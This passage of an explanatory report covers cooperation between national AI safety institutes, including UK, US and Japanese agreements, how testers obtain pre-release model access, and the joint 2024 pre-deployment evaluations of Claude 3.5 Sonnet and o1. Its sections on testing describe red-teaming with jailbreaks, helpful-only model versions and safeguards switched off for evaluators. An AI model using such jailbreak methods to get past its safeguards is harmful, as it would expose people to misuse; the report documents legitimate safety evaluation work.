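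The UK and Australia signed a memorandum while Australia's institute was still being set up. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes the institute as "currently being established". Canada had been in a similar position two years earlier.

Germany and the UK published a joint statement on 30 June 2026. The text, reproduced in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, involves Germany's digital and interior ministries as well as the German AI Safety and Security Institute. The partners plan to share best practice on evaluation, align their research priorities and exchange expertise, but they do not promise a joint test.

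In the German statement, digital minister Karsten Wildberger said that cooperation with the UK reflected Germany's membership of the EU and the powers that EU law gives to the AI Office. Germany can compare testing methods with the UK, but it cannot use a bilateral deal to take over the AI Office's role in supervising developers, a limit that did not apply to Canada or Singapore.

### What a smaller partner gains, and where the deals stall

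The Australian Government wrote that its memorandum with the UK would help it "draw on international expertise" and build its technical ability. The British institute publishes its evaluation software, Inspect, for free, so anyone can get some help without a formal agreement. A partnership can add what is not public, such as the reasons a test failed, results too sensitive to publish, or a colleague to call when a new model behaves strangely.

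The partner can offer research talent and money in return, as Canada has done, or staff to run part of a joint test. It also backs the British way of testing. Kendall's department planned to publish guidance on best practice in evaluation in July 2026, and it will have more influence if several governments already use it. None of the published texts includes a promise to give the partner access to an unreleased model.

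The most common weakness in these agreements is a lack of committed funding. The 2024 statement with Canada had no budget, and the earlier computing memorandum explicitly created no financial obligation. The Alignment Project progressed further than the promised secondments, probably in part because Canada set aside money for it and made a specific organisation responsible for spending it.

Timing also caused trouble, because Canada's institute had not yet opened when Donelan and Champagne made their statement, and so had no staff to arrange secondments or propose joint projects. By the time it opened, Donelan had left office. By July 2025 Solomon was handling the AI partnership for Canada, so neither of the ministers who had promised to work toward a memorandum was still responsible for the partnership. Their successors kept it and announced new versions of it, but had less reason to finish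 the original plan.

Canada has since signed more detailed agreements with other countries. Its institute signed a memorandum with South Korea's in July 2026 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026). The full text of Canada's March 2026 deal with Australia is public (Australian Government, *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, 2026). That deal is no more binding than the UK's. Each country pays its own costs, and the memorandum does not authorise sharing classified information.

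The memorandum does, however, set deadlines. Each side had to designate the people responsible for it within 30 days of its taking effect, and the two had to write a joint workplan within 180 days. Senior officials signed it, including one on behalf of the Canadian institute's executive director, so the deal depends less on a minister staying in post. Donelan and Champagne's statement set no deadline for the memorandum they had in mind and put no official in charge of negotiating it.

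## How the US and Japan matched their AI guidelines

The US and Japan began their cooperation on AI safety by comparing their guidance documents. In 2024 officials published a two-part crosswalk, which matches the terms and requirements of Japan's AI Guidelines for Business with those of the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the agency that housed the American institute. The two institutes do not appear to have published any bilateral tests.

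### What the two leaders announced

President Joe Biden received Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Washington on 10 April 2024, nine days after the UK and the US signed their memorandum. The *United States-Japan Joint Leaders’ Statement*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, addresses the institutes in one sentence. It commits the leaders to "strengthening collaboration between the national AI Safety Institutes" and to advancing the Hiroshima AI Process. The process is a G7 effort to develop international rules for AI that began under Japan's leadership in 2023.

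The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *FACT SHEET* (2024), issued for the visit, was more specific. The two governments planned to support each other in establishing the institutes, although Japan had launched its own two months earlier. They also committed to "future collaboration" on interoperable standards, methods and evaluations, and reported that the crosswalk was under way. The UK and the US had just promised a joint test, but the fact sheet included no such promise and gave the institutes no budget or deadline.

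The two institutes do not appear to have signed a memorandum with each other, then or since, although in the same joint statement the leaders celebrated one on quantum computing between NIST and Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. One likely reason is that the Japan AI Safety Institute had less to share under such an agreement. Its *Overview of the AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024) describes it as "not an R&D organization". It mainly studied standards and methods, which officials can compare without seeing a company's confidential model.

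### The two frameworks

NIST published its voluntary framework in January 2023 for organisations in any industry that design, develop, deploy or use AI. *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, summarises the framework's two parts. The first describes the harm that AI can do to people, organisations and larger systems such as global finance. The second sets out four functions: "govern" covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, "map" establishes what a system is for and whom it affects, "measure" analyses and tracks the risks, and "manage" assigns resources to deal with them. NIST divides each function into numbered outcomes, such as Govern 1.7, and suggests ways to achieve them in a companion Playbook.

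Japan's communications and economy ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April 2024, merging and updating their earlier guidelines. The new guidelines are voluntary. They distinguish between developers, who build AI systems; providers, who offer them as products or services; and business users, with an appendix for each group.

NIST organises its advice mainly by risk-management task, while the Japanese ministries give more weight to a company's role. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system can turn to the Japanese appendix for business users. In NIST's framework, the hospital would have to search all four functions for the outcomes that apply to buyers.

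### How officials built the crosswalk

According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, work on the crosswalk started in January 2024, a month before the institute launched and three months before the ministries published the guidelines. The institute dates the first part, which compares terms, to 30 April 2024 and the second, which compares concepts, to 18 September.

The two countries can use the same word differently, so it makes sense to compare their terms first. The Japanese institute's definition of AI safety includes fairness, privacy, security and transparency, whereas NIST's Playbook treats safety, fairness and privacy as separate topics. In July 2024 the institute published a Japanese translation of NIST's framework. It checked the text with the US Departments of Commerce and State so that both countries would interpret it the same way.

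NIST's *Crosswalk 2* consists mainly of a table with 39 topics from the Playbook. For each topic, one column lists the relevant NIST outcomes and another the sections of the guidelines that Japan identified as a match. A final column records similarities and differences. Officials noted a difference on only six topics:

| Topic | NIST's framework | Japan's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks (attempts to trick or manipulate a system) | Recognises the risk and suggests red-teaming | Recognise the risk |
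| Deployment | Regular monitoring after release | Regular monitoring, plus incentives for reporting problems |
| Decommissioning | Mechanisms and responsibilities for safe retirement | Disclosure to stakeholders after a system or service ends |
| Diversity | Diverse teams with expertise from several disciplines | Diverse teams |
| Drift (a system's behaviour changing over time) | Recognises the risk and stresses regular monitoring | Recognise the risk |
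| Pre-trained models | Monitoring for many risks, including bias and privacy, and controls on outside technology | More detail on security, including how to detect and remove poisoned data or models |

The entry for the other 33 topics is "No differences noted". A footnote explains that officials found no major conceptual differences on these topics, but that smaller ones may exist. Some matches look uneven. For risk tolerance (how much risk an organisation will accept), the table lists seven NIST outcomes and one entry from a Japanese appendix. For risky emergent behaviour, it lists five outcomes and one Japanese section. Counting references is a crude measure of depth, since one section may be long, but the two frameworks may not require equally much of a company on these topics.

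The table's topics all come from the American Playbook, so a subject that only the Japanese ministries cover would have no row of its own. An American company that relied on the table alone could miss a recommendation in the Japanese guidelines.

### An example: retiring an AI system

The row on decommissioning shows how a company would use the crosswalk. For a bank retiring a system that screens loan applications, the row lists Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4 from the NIST framework, which emphasize mechanisms and responsibilities for a safe shutdown. It also lists two Japanese entries, both from the appendix for business users, which focus on what the company must disclose to stakeholders after the system is no longer in use.

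A bank that already follows NIST's AI guidelines should know who has the authority to switch the system off and how to do so without disrupting other work. To follow the Japanese guidelines as well, it would still have to decide whom to inform, perhaps the applicants and the supplier, and what to tell them. A bank that started with the Japanese guidelines would have a plan for informing people but might not have put anyone in charge of the shutdown.

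The table contains only section numbers and a one-sentence comparison, so the bank would need to read both frameworks for the details. Both frameworks are voluntary, so it could ignore the difference unless it had promised a customer or regulator that it would follow both.

### What a crosswalk can and cannot do

A crosswalk can make it cheaper for a company to follow two frameworks, because the company can reuse its existing records and procedures and add only what is missing. NIST had already mapped its framework to international standards and other countries' guidelines, so the Japanese institute argued that companies could also use NIST's framework to compare the Japanese guidelines with those. Such indirect comparisons are less reliable, because small differences that officials left out at each step can add up.

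The Japanese institute also drew on the crosswalk to develop a guide to evaluating AI safety, published on the same day as the crosswalk's second part, and a guide to red-teaming, published a week later. Red-teaming was one of the subjects that officials had found the American framework emphasized more.

Making or using a crosswalk does not involve running a model. A company could follow every recommendation in both frameworks and still release a model with safeguards that fail under attack. The two frameworks also remain separate, and neither government promises in the crosswalk to treat following one as equivalent to following the other. The Japanese institute wrote that the exercise allowed it to "confirm the interoperability" of the two countries' approaches to risk management, which is a stronger conclusion than the footnote on undetected differences supports.

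A crosswalk can also go out of date. *Crosswalk 2* links to the April 2024 edition of the Japanese guidelines, but the ministries have since released version 1.1 in 2025 and version 1.2 in March 2026. It is unclear whether officials have updated the comparison. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) includes a plan to standardise the procedure for making crosswalks and extend it to other resources, such as the datasets that evaluators use.

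### The earlier crosswalk with Singapore

NIST and Singapore's IMDA had published a similar crosswalk on 13 October 2023, before either country had an AI safety institute. It links NIST's framework with AI Verify, a voluntary Singaporean scheme that combines checks on a company's processes with software for testing its AI system. Officials matched the process checks to NIST's categories, and one check could match several. They did not map the technical tests because, according to FPF, NIST's framework had no testing software to compare them with. A company could still use the tests to follow NIST's advice, for example by measuring whether a model performs equally well for different groups of people. At the time, AI Verify worked only with models trained on labelled examples to classify things or predict values, not with generative AI such as chatbots. The Singaporean crosswalk therefore came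 closer to testing than the Japanese one, but not for the models that the institutes later evaluated.

### The technology deal of October 2025

The US and Japan renewed their partnership as part of a broader memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, quantum technology, fusion energy, space, telecommunications, and pharmaceutical supply chains. Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister for science and technology policy, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed it in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. The US had signed a deal of the same name with the UK the month before.

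The *Memorandum of Cooperation, Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025) sets out the two governments' plans to work on "advancing and refocusing the partnership" between the Japanese institute and CAISI. The new shared mission is "to promote AI innovation by fostering a secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem". The institutes are to work towards best practice in metrology, the science of measurement, and help develop industry standards. They are also to improve understanding of advanced models and of AI in particular sectors, to encourage more organisations to adopt AI.

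In April 2024 the governments spoke of evaluations for AI safety. In the new clause, the word "safety" appears only in the Japanese institute's name. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) links the change to "coordinated U.S.-Japanese AI exports". The governments did not mention joint tests, but the new mission does not rule them out, since the institutes could test a model to understand it better.

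The US and Japan also intend the crosswalk to promote mutual understanding of their AI guidelines, so that they can harmonise practices where applicable.

Neither institute signed the memorandum, though it is the closest they have come to a signed agreement. Onoda signed for the Cabinet Office, which leads the council that reviews government policy for the Japanese institute, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). Kratsios's office does not run CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. The memorandum is not legally binding and does not commit either government to spending money. Either can withdraw, with 180 days' notice if they cannot agree on an end date.

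On 4 June 2026, the US and Japanese governments announced that each would contribute $500 million over five years to joint research using AI for science under the Genesis Mission, an American programme, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. to Collaborate on AI-Driven Scientific Development*. The partners include American national laboratories and the University of Tokyo, and their plans include automated laboratories for complex experiments.

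### Work between the institutes since 2024

Most of the recorded contacts between the two institutes are conversations. In 2024 the Japanese institute joined panel discussions with the American institute's director at Stanford in April and at a Singapore technology conference in May. Its March 2026 report lists the US among the partners with which it exchanged views. The report describes joint tests run through the Network, but none with CAISI alone.

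Limited staff may partly explain this. The Japanese institute had about 30 people in March 2026, including part-time staff, the same number as in January 2025. The institute put CAISI's staff at about 60 and the British institute's at about 200. A government plan adopted in December 2025 calls for roughly doubling the Japanese institute's staff.

The Japan AI Safety Institute has also made agreements directly with American developers. The day after Onoda and Kratsios signed their deal, it signed a memorandum with Anthropic on sharing information about how to evaluate models (Japan AI Safety Institute, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。*, 2025). It signed another with OpenAI on 29 May 2026, covering safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity (Japan AI Safety Institute, *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。*, 2026). The published summaries describe commitments to exchange views and best practice, but not to give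 access to unreleased models. The agreements still give the institute a direct relationship with the companies whose consent it would need for such access.

The institute may soon have more to offer a testing partner, because it plans to build facilities for independent evaluation of AI and use them to study how people could misuse frontier models. In June 2026 the government released a draft revision of its national AI plan that includes more cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers on such risks. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that officials were thinking of advanced models such as Claude Mythos when they warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

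Japan's work with South Korea has recently become more practical. On 8 and 9 October 2026, about 30 researchers and engineers from the two countries' institutes held their first joint technical workshop (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). The Korean team presented its work on red-teaming multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. There is no public record of a similar workshop between the Japanese institute and CAISI.

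US and Japanese business leaders met in Washington in October 2026 and called for AI governance that works across borders. In a statement quoted in Jiji Press' *Japanese, U.S. Biz Leaders Call for AI Governance Cooperation*, they urged the institutes to cooperate "to avoid a fragmented playing field". Officials had started the crosswalk almost three years earlier to address much the same problem.

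## How two institutes get access to the same unreleased model

A joint test of an unreleased model requires the developer's consent, because the memorandum of April 2024 gave neither institute the power to demand access. The company has to give access to both institutes, or give it to one and allow that institute to share what it learns with the other.

### The agreements with developers

The companies' voluntary understanding at Bletchley Park did not entitle the British institute to access any particular model, so it had to arrange access with each company. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which draws on its first year of work, mentions "several pre-deployment tests", or tests done before a model's public release.

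The American institute used a more formal arrangement, announcing separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after release. The institute and each company also planned joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. A company could therefore hold back a model without breaking the law.

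The American institute also planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements, "in close collaboration with its partners" at the British institute. The two institutes could hardly advise a company together unless both were allowed to see some of the results, so the companies had presumably accepted some sharing between the institutes. They had not, however, promised to admit British testers by doing so.

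Both companies extended the work in 2025. OpenAI had voluntary agreements with both institutes by September, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Its work with CAISI had grown from measuring models' abilities to attacking finished products such as ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The UK AI Security Institute concentrated on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic also worked with both institutes. The UK institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the two companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

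On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older deals to match the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Meta, which also develops advanced models, was not among the five companies. NIST now listed a clear view of international AI competition among the agreements' purposes and left out the British institute, which it had named as a partner in 2024.

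Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, and the institute's website advertises a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The company had also let the institute test Gemini 3 before release. A parliamentary question in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. Outsiders therefore cannot list the unreleased models that both institutes have seen.

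### What the testers receive

Black-box access to a near-final version of a model shows how the product will behave for an ordinary user, but it may not reveal everything the model can do. If a model refuses to explain a step in making a pathogen, testers cannot tell whether it cannot answer or its safeguards are blocking the answer. If the safeguards are blocking it, someone who later bypasses them could get the answer.

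The AI Security Institute asks the developer for two versions of the model, the one the public will use and a "helpful only" version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The institute also wants to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further on particular tasks. Before and during the test, it wants regular discussions with the company's evaluators, including their internal results, so that it can check its own results against theirs.

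OpenAI says that in 2025 it gave the British institute prototypes of its safeguard systems, model versions with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. It also turned off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately, and suspended the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers would have none of these advantages, so a flaw found this way may be much harder for them to exploit than it was in testing, as OpenAI said of some of the institute's findings.

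American companies also frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other US agencies may join its tests, and the 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings, according to NIST. Classified work lets testers use secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. It probably also makes results harder to share with a foreign partner, even one whose own testers have had access to the same model.

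### The test window

Developers usually offer a model for testing shortly before they plan to release it, so the British institute has sorted its tests into tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If the results are worrying or surprising, specialists spend another one to two weeks exploring the model by hand. The deepest tests, which can include experiments with human participants, can take several weeks.

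To save time, the institute designs its tests and drafts a report template before it receives the model. Two institutes can also agree during this preparation which tasks each will run, but they still depend on the developer's timetable. In 2024, the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet during a "limited period" of access and called their findings preliminary partly because of this, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

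Testing an earlier model would give the institutes more time. The AI Security Institute was considering doing most of its work on a "proxy", an available model similar enough to the one the company will release. It acknowledged that nobody had settled how similar the two must be. A developer may train the model further or change its safeguards after the test, and a small change to a safeguard can fix one weakness or create another. The institutes therefore limited their conclusions in the Sonnet report to the version of the safeguards they had tested.

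Some testing happens after release, when it can still protect users but can no longer inform the decision to release. In 2025, CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, but attacked the product itself once it was public. Within one business day, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses CAISI reported.

### From the first report to publication

The institutes normally share their findings with the developer first. In the Sonnet test, the two institutes did this before the release, which gave Anthropic a chance to respond. OpenAI and the British institute met about once a week in the summer of 2025. The testers attacked a prototype, the company strengthened it, and the testers attacked again.

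The institutes also have to protect their tests from the developer. If a company records the questions, it could train its next model on them, and good scores would prove little. The British institute asks companies to guarantee that they will not log its prompts. This matters more in a partnership, because a leak during one institute's tests could spoil the same questions for the other.

To protect companies' commercial secrets, the British institute shows the details of each test only to staff on a named list, and gives a separate code name to each main company and each pre-deployment exercise. Two institutes with access to the same model can still compare scores, but if only one has access, its partner needs permission even to learn that the test is taking place.

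Some findings may not reach the developer in full. A test of whether a model helps with a biological weapon can reveal what the government knows about such weapons. The British institute wrote that it was still working out how to disclose findings that bear on national security.

The institutes must then decide what to publish. They published their report on the Sonnet test on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The British institute withheld its biology findings, so that part of the joint report covers only the American tests, and readers cannot check whether the two teams agreed on one of the most sensitive questions.

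ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the American centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking since August why its reports on AI systems had ceased. The centre had also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). If one partner publishes nothing, the public can learn of a shared result only from the other, which may need its partner's consent to release it.

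### Refused access in 2026

In April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and its sister model Fable before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

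Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, for approved partners on 1 September without giving the British institute access, although it had given access to similar organisations in the US. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Anthropic had not answered IT Pro's request for comment when the article appeared.

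The closest thing to a public explanation came from the British institute. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, it wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that no organisation outside the US had access. That statement does not include the reason for the restriction. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the UK had not lost access to American models in general.

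Later that month the dispute widened. According to a Politico report summarised by The Tribune, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Politico relied on two anonymous sources, one a senior administration official. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

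If the report is accurate, the US government was delaying the British tests despite signing the 2024 memorandum with the UK, though the published commitments did not rule that out. It had already used a stronger means of control in June, when it temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in effect barring foreign users from both.

On 12 October Narayan announced that the UK had secured access to the latest generation of models before release. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presents this as a reversal by Washington that followed lobbying by Narayan and meetings between ministers and technology executives. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Narayan as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about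 the permanence of any outcome".

### Whether voluntary access is enough

Critics of the voluntary system have two complaints. The first is about independence. Rishi Sunak told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The second is that institutes can lose access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models, but argue that its way of working is under threat because it relies on the companies' goodwill, an argument the Mythos 5.1 case supports.

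British ministers have defended the voluntary system by citing its results. When an MP asked in October 2025 about making pre-release tests compulsory, Narayan answered that the institute worked with developers voluntarily and had tested more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That total is evidence that companies often cooperate, but it does not show how many models they kept back or how much time and access they allowed.

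OpenAI's better argument is that continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single test before launch. Its engineers built special configurations for the British testers and changed them as results came in. A law could force a company to hand over a model, but it would be hard to write one that produced this kind of help. OpenAI also has an interest in staying unregulated. Companies can benefit from free expert testing, and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, called rigorous tests "essential to building trust and confidence" in advanced systems. The incentive to cooperate is weakest when a launch is urgent or a finding would be embarrassing.

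Neither government has so far required developers to give access to their models. Keir Starmer, as prime minister, reportedly retreated from a manifesto promise to regulate AI companies after Donald Trump's election (CyberScoop, *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*). The Trump administration was considering mandatory reviews in May 2026 but settled on a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which it completed in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the outline. The administration had not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so the public could not see what access it expects of developers.

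The voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House that month has checks that include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by company boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. None of these is a test by a government institute. Scott Kupor, vice chair of Trump's new AI task force, has said that officials will not simply "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that his group is considering how the government could independently verify safety claims.

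Compulsory testing in one country would not guarantee joint tests. An American law could give CAISI access to every major model, but the British institute might still need US permission to test them. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a company could respond by launching there later, or not at all. Joint tests would be dependable only if the US let the British institute test American models before release and developers' contracts let the two institutes compare findings.

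## The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of two pre-deployment tests. On 19 November they reported how Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed in tests of biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. On 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released o1, they reported that model's results in the same areas except safeguards.

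Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an upgraded version under the same name on 22 October. The British institute tested the June version alone before its release and shared the results with the American institute, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the autumn, staff from both institutes tested the upgraded version before its release.

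### Who ran which test

In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI explained that each institute ran its own independent tests, while the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. They took the same approach with o1. Both institutes covered every area with tests of their own:

| Area | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Cybench, 40 public hacking challenges | 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private |
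| Biology | LAB-Bench, 1,166 multiple-choice questions on research tasks | Results not published |
| Software and AI development | MLAgentBench, nine machine-learning tasks | 14 groups of tasks in software, machine learning and general reasoning |
| Safeguards (Sonnet only) | Harmful requests combined with jailbreaks | Harmful requests combined with jailbreaks |

MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and described the testing as parallel. That fairly describes how the institutes ran the tests, but they did share material. The American institute adapted its cyber and machine-learning tests to run on Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, and used a jailbreak that the British had developed against the June version of Sonnet. For o1, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security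 Agency also advised the American institute on cyberattacks, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security advised it on biology.

Running different tests let the US and UK institutes test more in the time they had, but neither repeated the other's work, so a mistake in one institute's test could easily go unnoticed. The two institutes worked on the problem of comparing results in a separate trial with Singapore's institute, using Meta's Llama 3.1. All three described that trial as a proof of concept.

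### The common procedure

The institutes first ran the model on a development set of practice tasks. Staff read the records by hand, looking for faults in the test that might be lowering the model's performance. They then adjusted the prompts and software, ran the full set of tasks, reviewed the results and wrote their report. With o1, some problems remained after the full run, so they returned to the practice tasks, made further repairs and ran the full set again.

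A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with its ability. During the Sonnet test, the model sometimes found the right answer to a British hacking challenge but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. Staff identified those cases and counted them as correct. Real users would learn to work around such problems, so a test that didn't correct for them would underestimate what people could do with the model.

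Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, able to use software tools to work towards a goal in several steps. The testing software sends the model the task, a list of its tools and a record of its actions so far. The model replies with a command, which the software runs on an isolated virtual computer. The software adds the output to the record and sends the updated record back to the model, repeating the process until the model finishes the task or runs out of steps. The American hacking tests limited each attempt to 100 messages.

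The institutes also ran older models through the same tasks. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its June version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1 released in September. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet. If a model that has been public for months scores as well as the new one, the new release probably adds little to what an attacker can already do.

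Such comparisons can still mislead, because a testing setup may suit one model better than another. For the Sonnet test, the institutes tuned their agents mainly to the two versions of Sonnet. They did this to avoid missing a large jump in dangerous abilities, but acknowledged that it could create arbitrary differences, particularly small ones, between models.

### Pass@N

A person using a model to break into a computer can usually tell whether an attempt worked and try again if it did not. For such tasks, the institutes reported Pass@N, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. They usually gave the model ten attempts (Pass@10).

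If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of solving the task at least once. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of success per attempt. At 30% per attempt, the chance over ten attempts is 97%.

Pass@10 is appropriate when an attacker can fail without consequence, but it overstates the danger if one failed attempt would trigger an alarm. It also hides a model's reliability, because a task solved once in ten attempts counts as much as one solved every time. The institutes therefore also published Pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. On the American hacking challenges, o1 scored 45% on Pass@10 and 34.5% on Pass@1.

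### The main scores

The table gives the main scores as percentages, next to those of the best comparison model in each test. The cyber scores are Pass@10, the MLAgentBench score is an average level of improvement, and the other British scores are success rates for single attempts.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (US) | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
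| Cyber, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90 | 82 | 79 | 90 |
| Cyber, apprentice level (UK) | 36 | 29 | 46 or 36 | 46 |
| MLAgentBench (US) | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| Machine learning (UK) | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

### Is 45% better than 35%?

Researchers at Stanford University built Cybench from challenges set at four professional-level hacking competitions. Each challenge requires finding a hidden piece of text called a flag, which software can check automatically. In the table, o1 has its largest lead on this test, solving 18 of the 40 challenges. The best comparison models, the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview, solved 14 each.

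Forty challenges are a small sample of those the institute could have chosen, so the scores are uncertain. In the technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) expressed this uncertainty as a standard error, which estimates how far a score would typically move if they had drawn a different set of similar tasks. When a model either passes or fails each task, the formula is the square root of p(1 − p)/(N − 1), where p now stands for the score and N for the number of tasks. For o1's score of 45%, that is the square root of 0.45 × 0.55 / 39, which is about 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The standard error of the 35% score is 7.6 points.

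If the errors in the two scores are independent, the error in the gap between them is about 11 points, the square root of 8.0² + 7.6². The gap itself is only 10 points. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, more than a third of the time.

That calculation slightly understates the evidence that o1 was ahead, because both models attempted the same 40 challenges and an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. The challenges on which the models differed are more informative. o1 solved everything that the upgraded Sonnet solved, plus four more. If the two models had been equally likely to be the only one to solve each of those four, o1 would have solved all four one time in 16. This is better evidence that o1 was ahead, but still not strong evidence.

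o1 solved three challenges that no other model solved, all in cryptography. It solved one in all ten attempts, another in three of ten and the last in only one. If o1's true chance of solving that last challenge was 10% per attempt, it would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time. The most convincing sign of progress was therefore the one challenge that o1 solved every time. The institutes reported that o1 performed about as well as the comparison models except in cryptography.

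The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 Cybench challenges in the November report and 14 in the December one, so a model's score can differ by one challenge between reports. In November it solved one fewer than o1-preview, which the institutes treated as no real difference.

Cybench also records how long the fastest human team took to solve each challenge. No model in either report solved any of the 16 challenges with a fastest human time of more than 75 minutes. The institute warned that these times are only a rough guide to human ability, partly because the competitions had different rules and team sizes.

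The 100-message limit may have held o1 back more than the other models. Cutting Sonnet's limit to 50 messages lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point, so Sonnet probably had little to gain from a longer attempt. o1 was still solving additional challenges at message counts where the other models had largely stopped improving.

### The British hacking tests

The British institute used 47 challenges, of which 15 came from a public competition and 32 were private. Private tasks reduce the risk that a model has seen the tasks and their solutions in its training data. Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones. That could mean some public solutions had leaked into its training, but there were too few tasks to tell.

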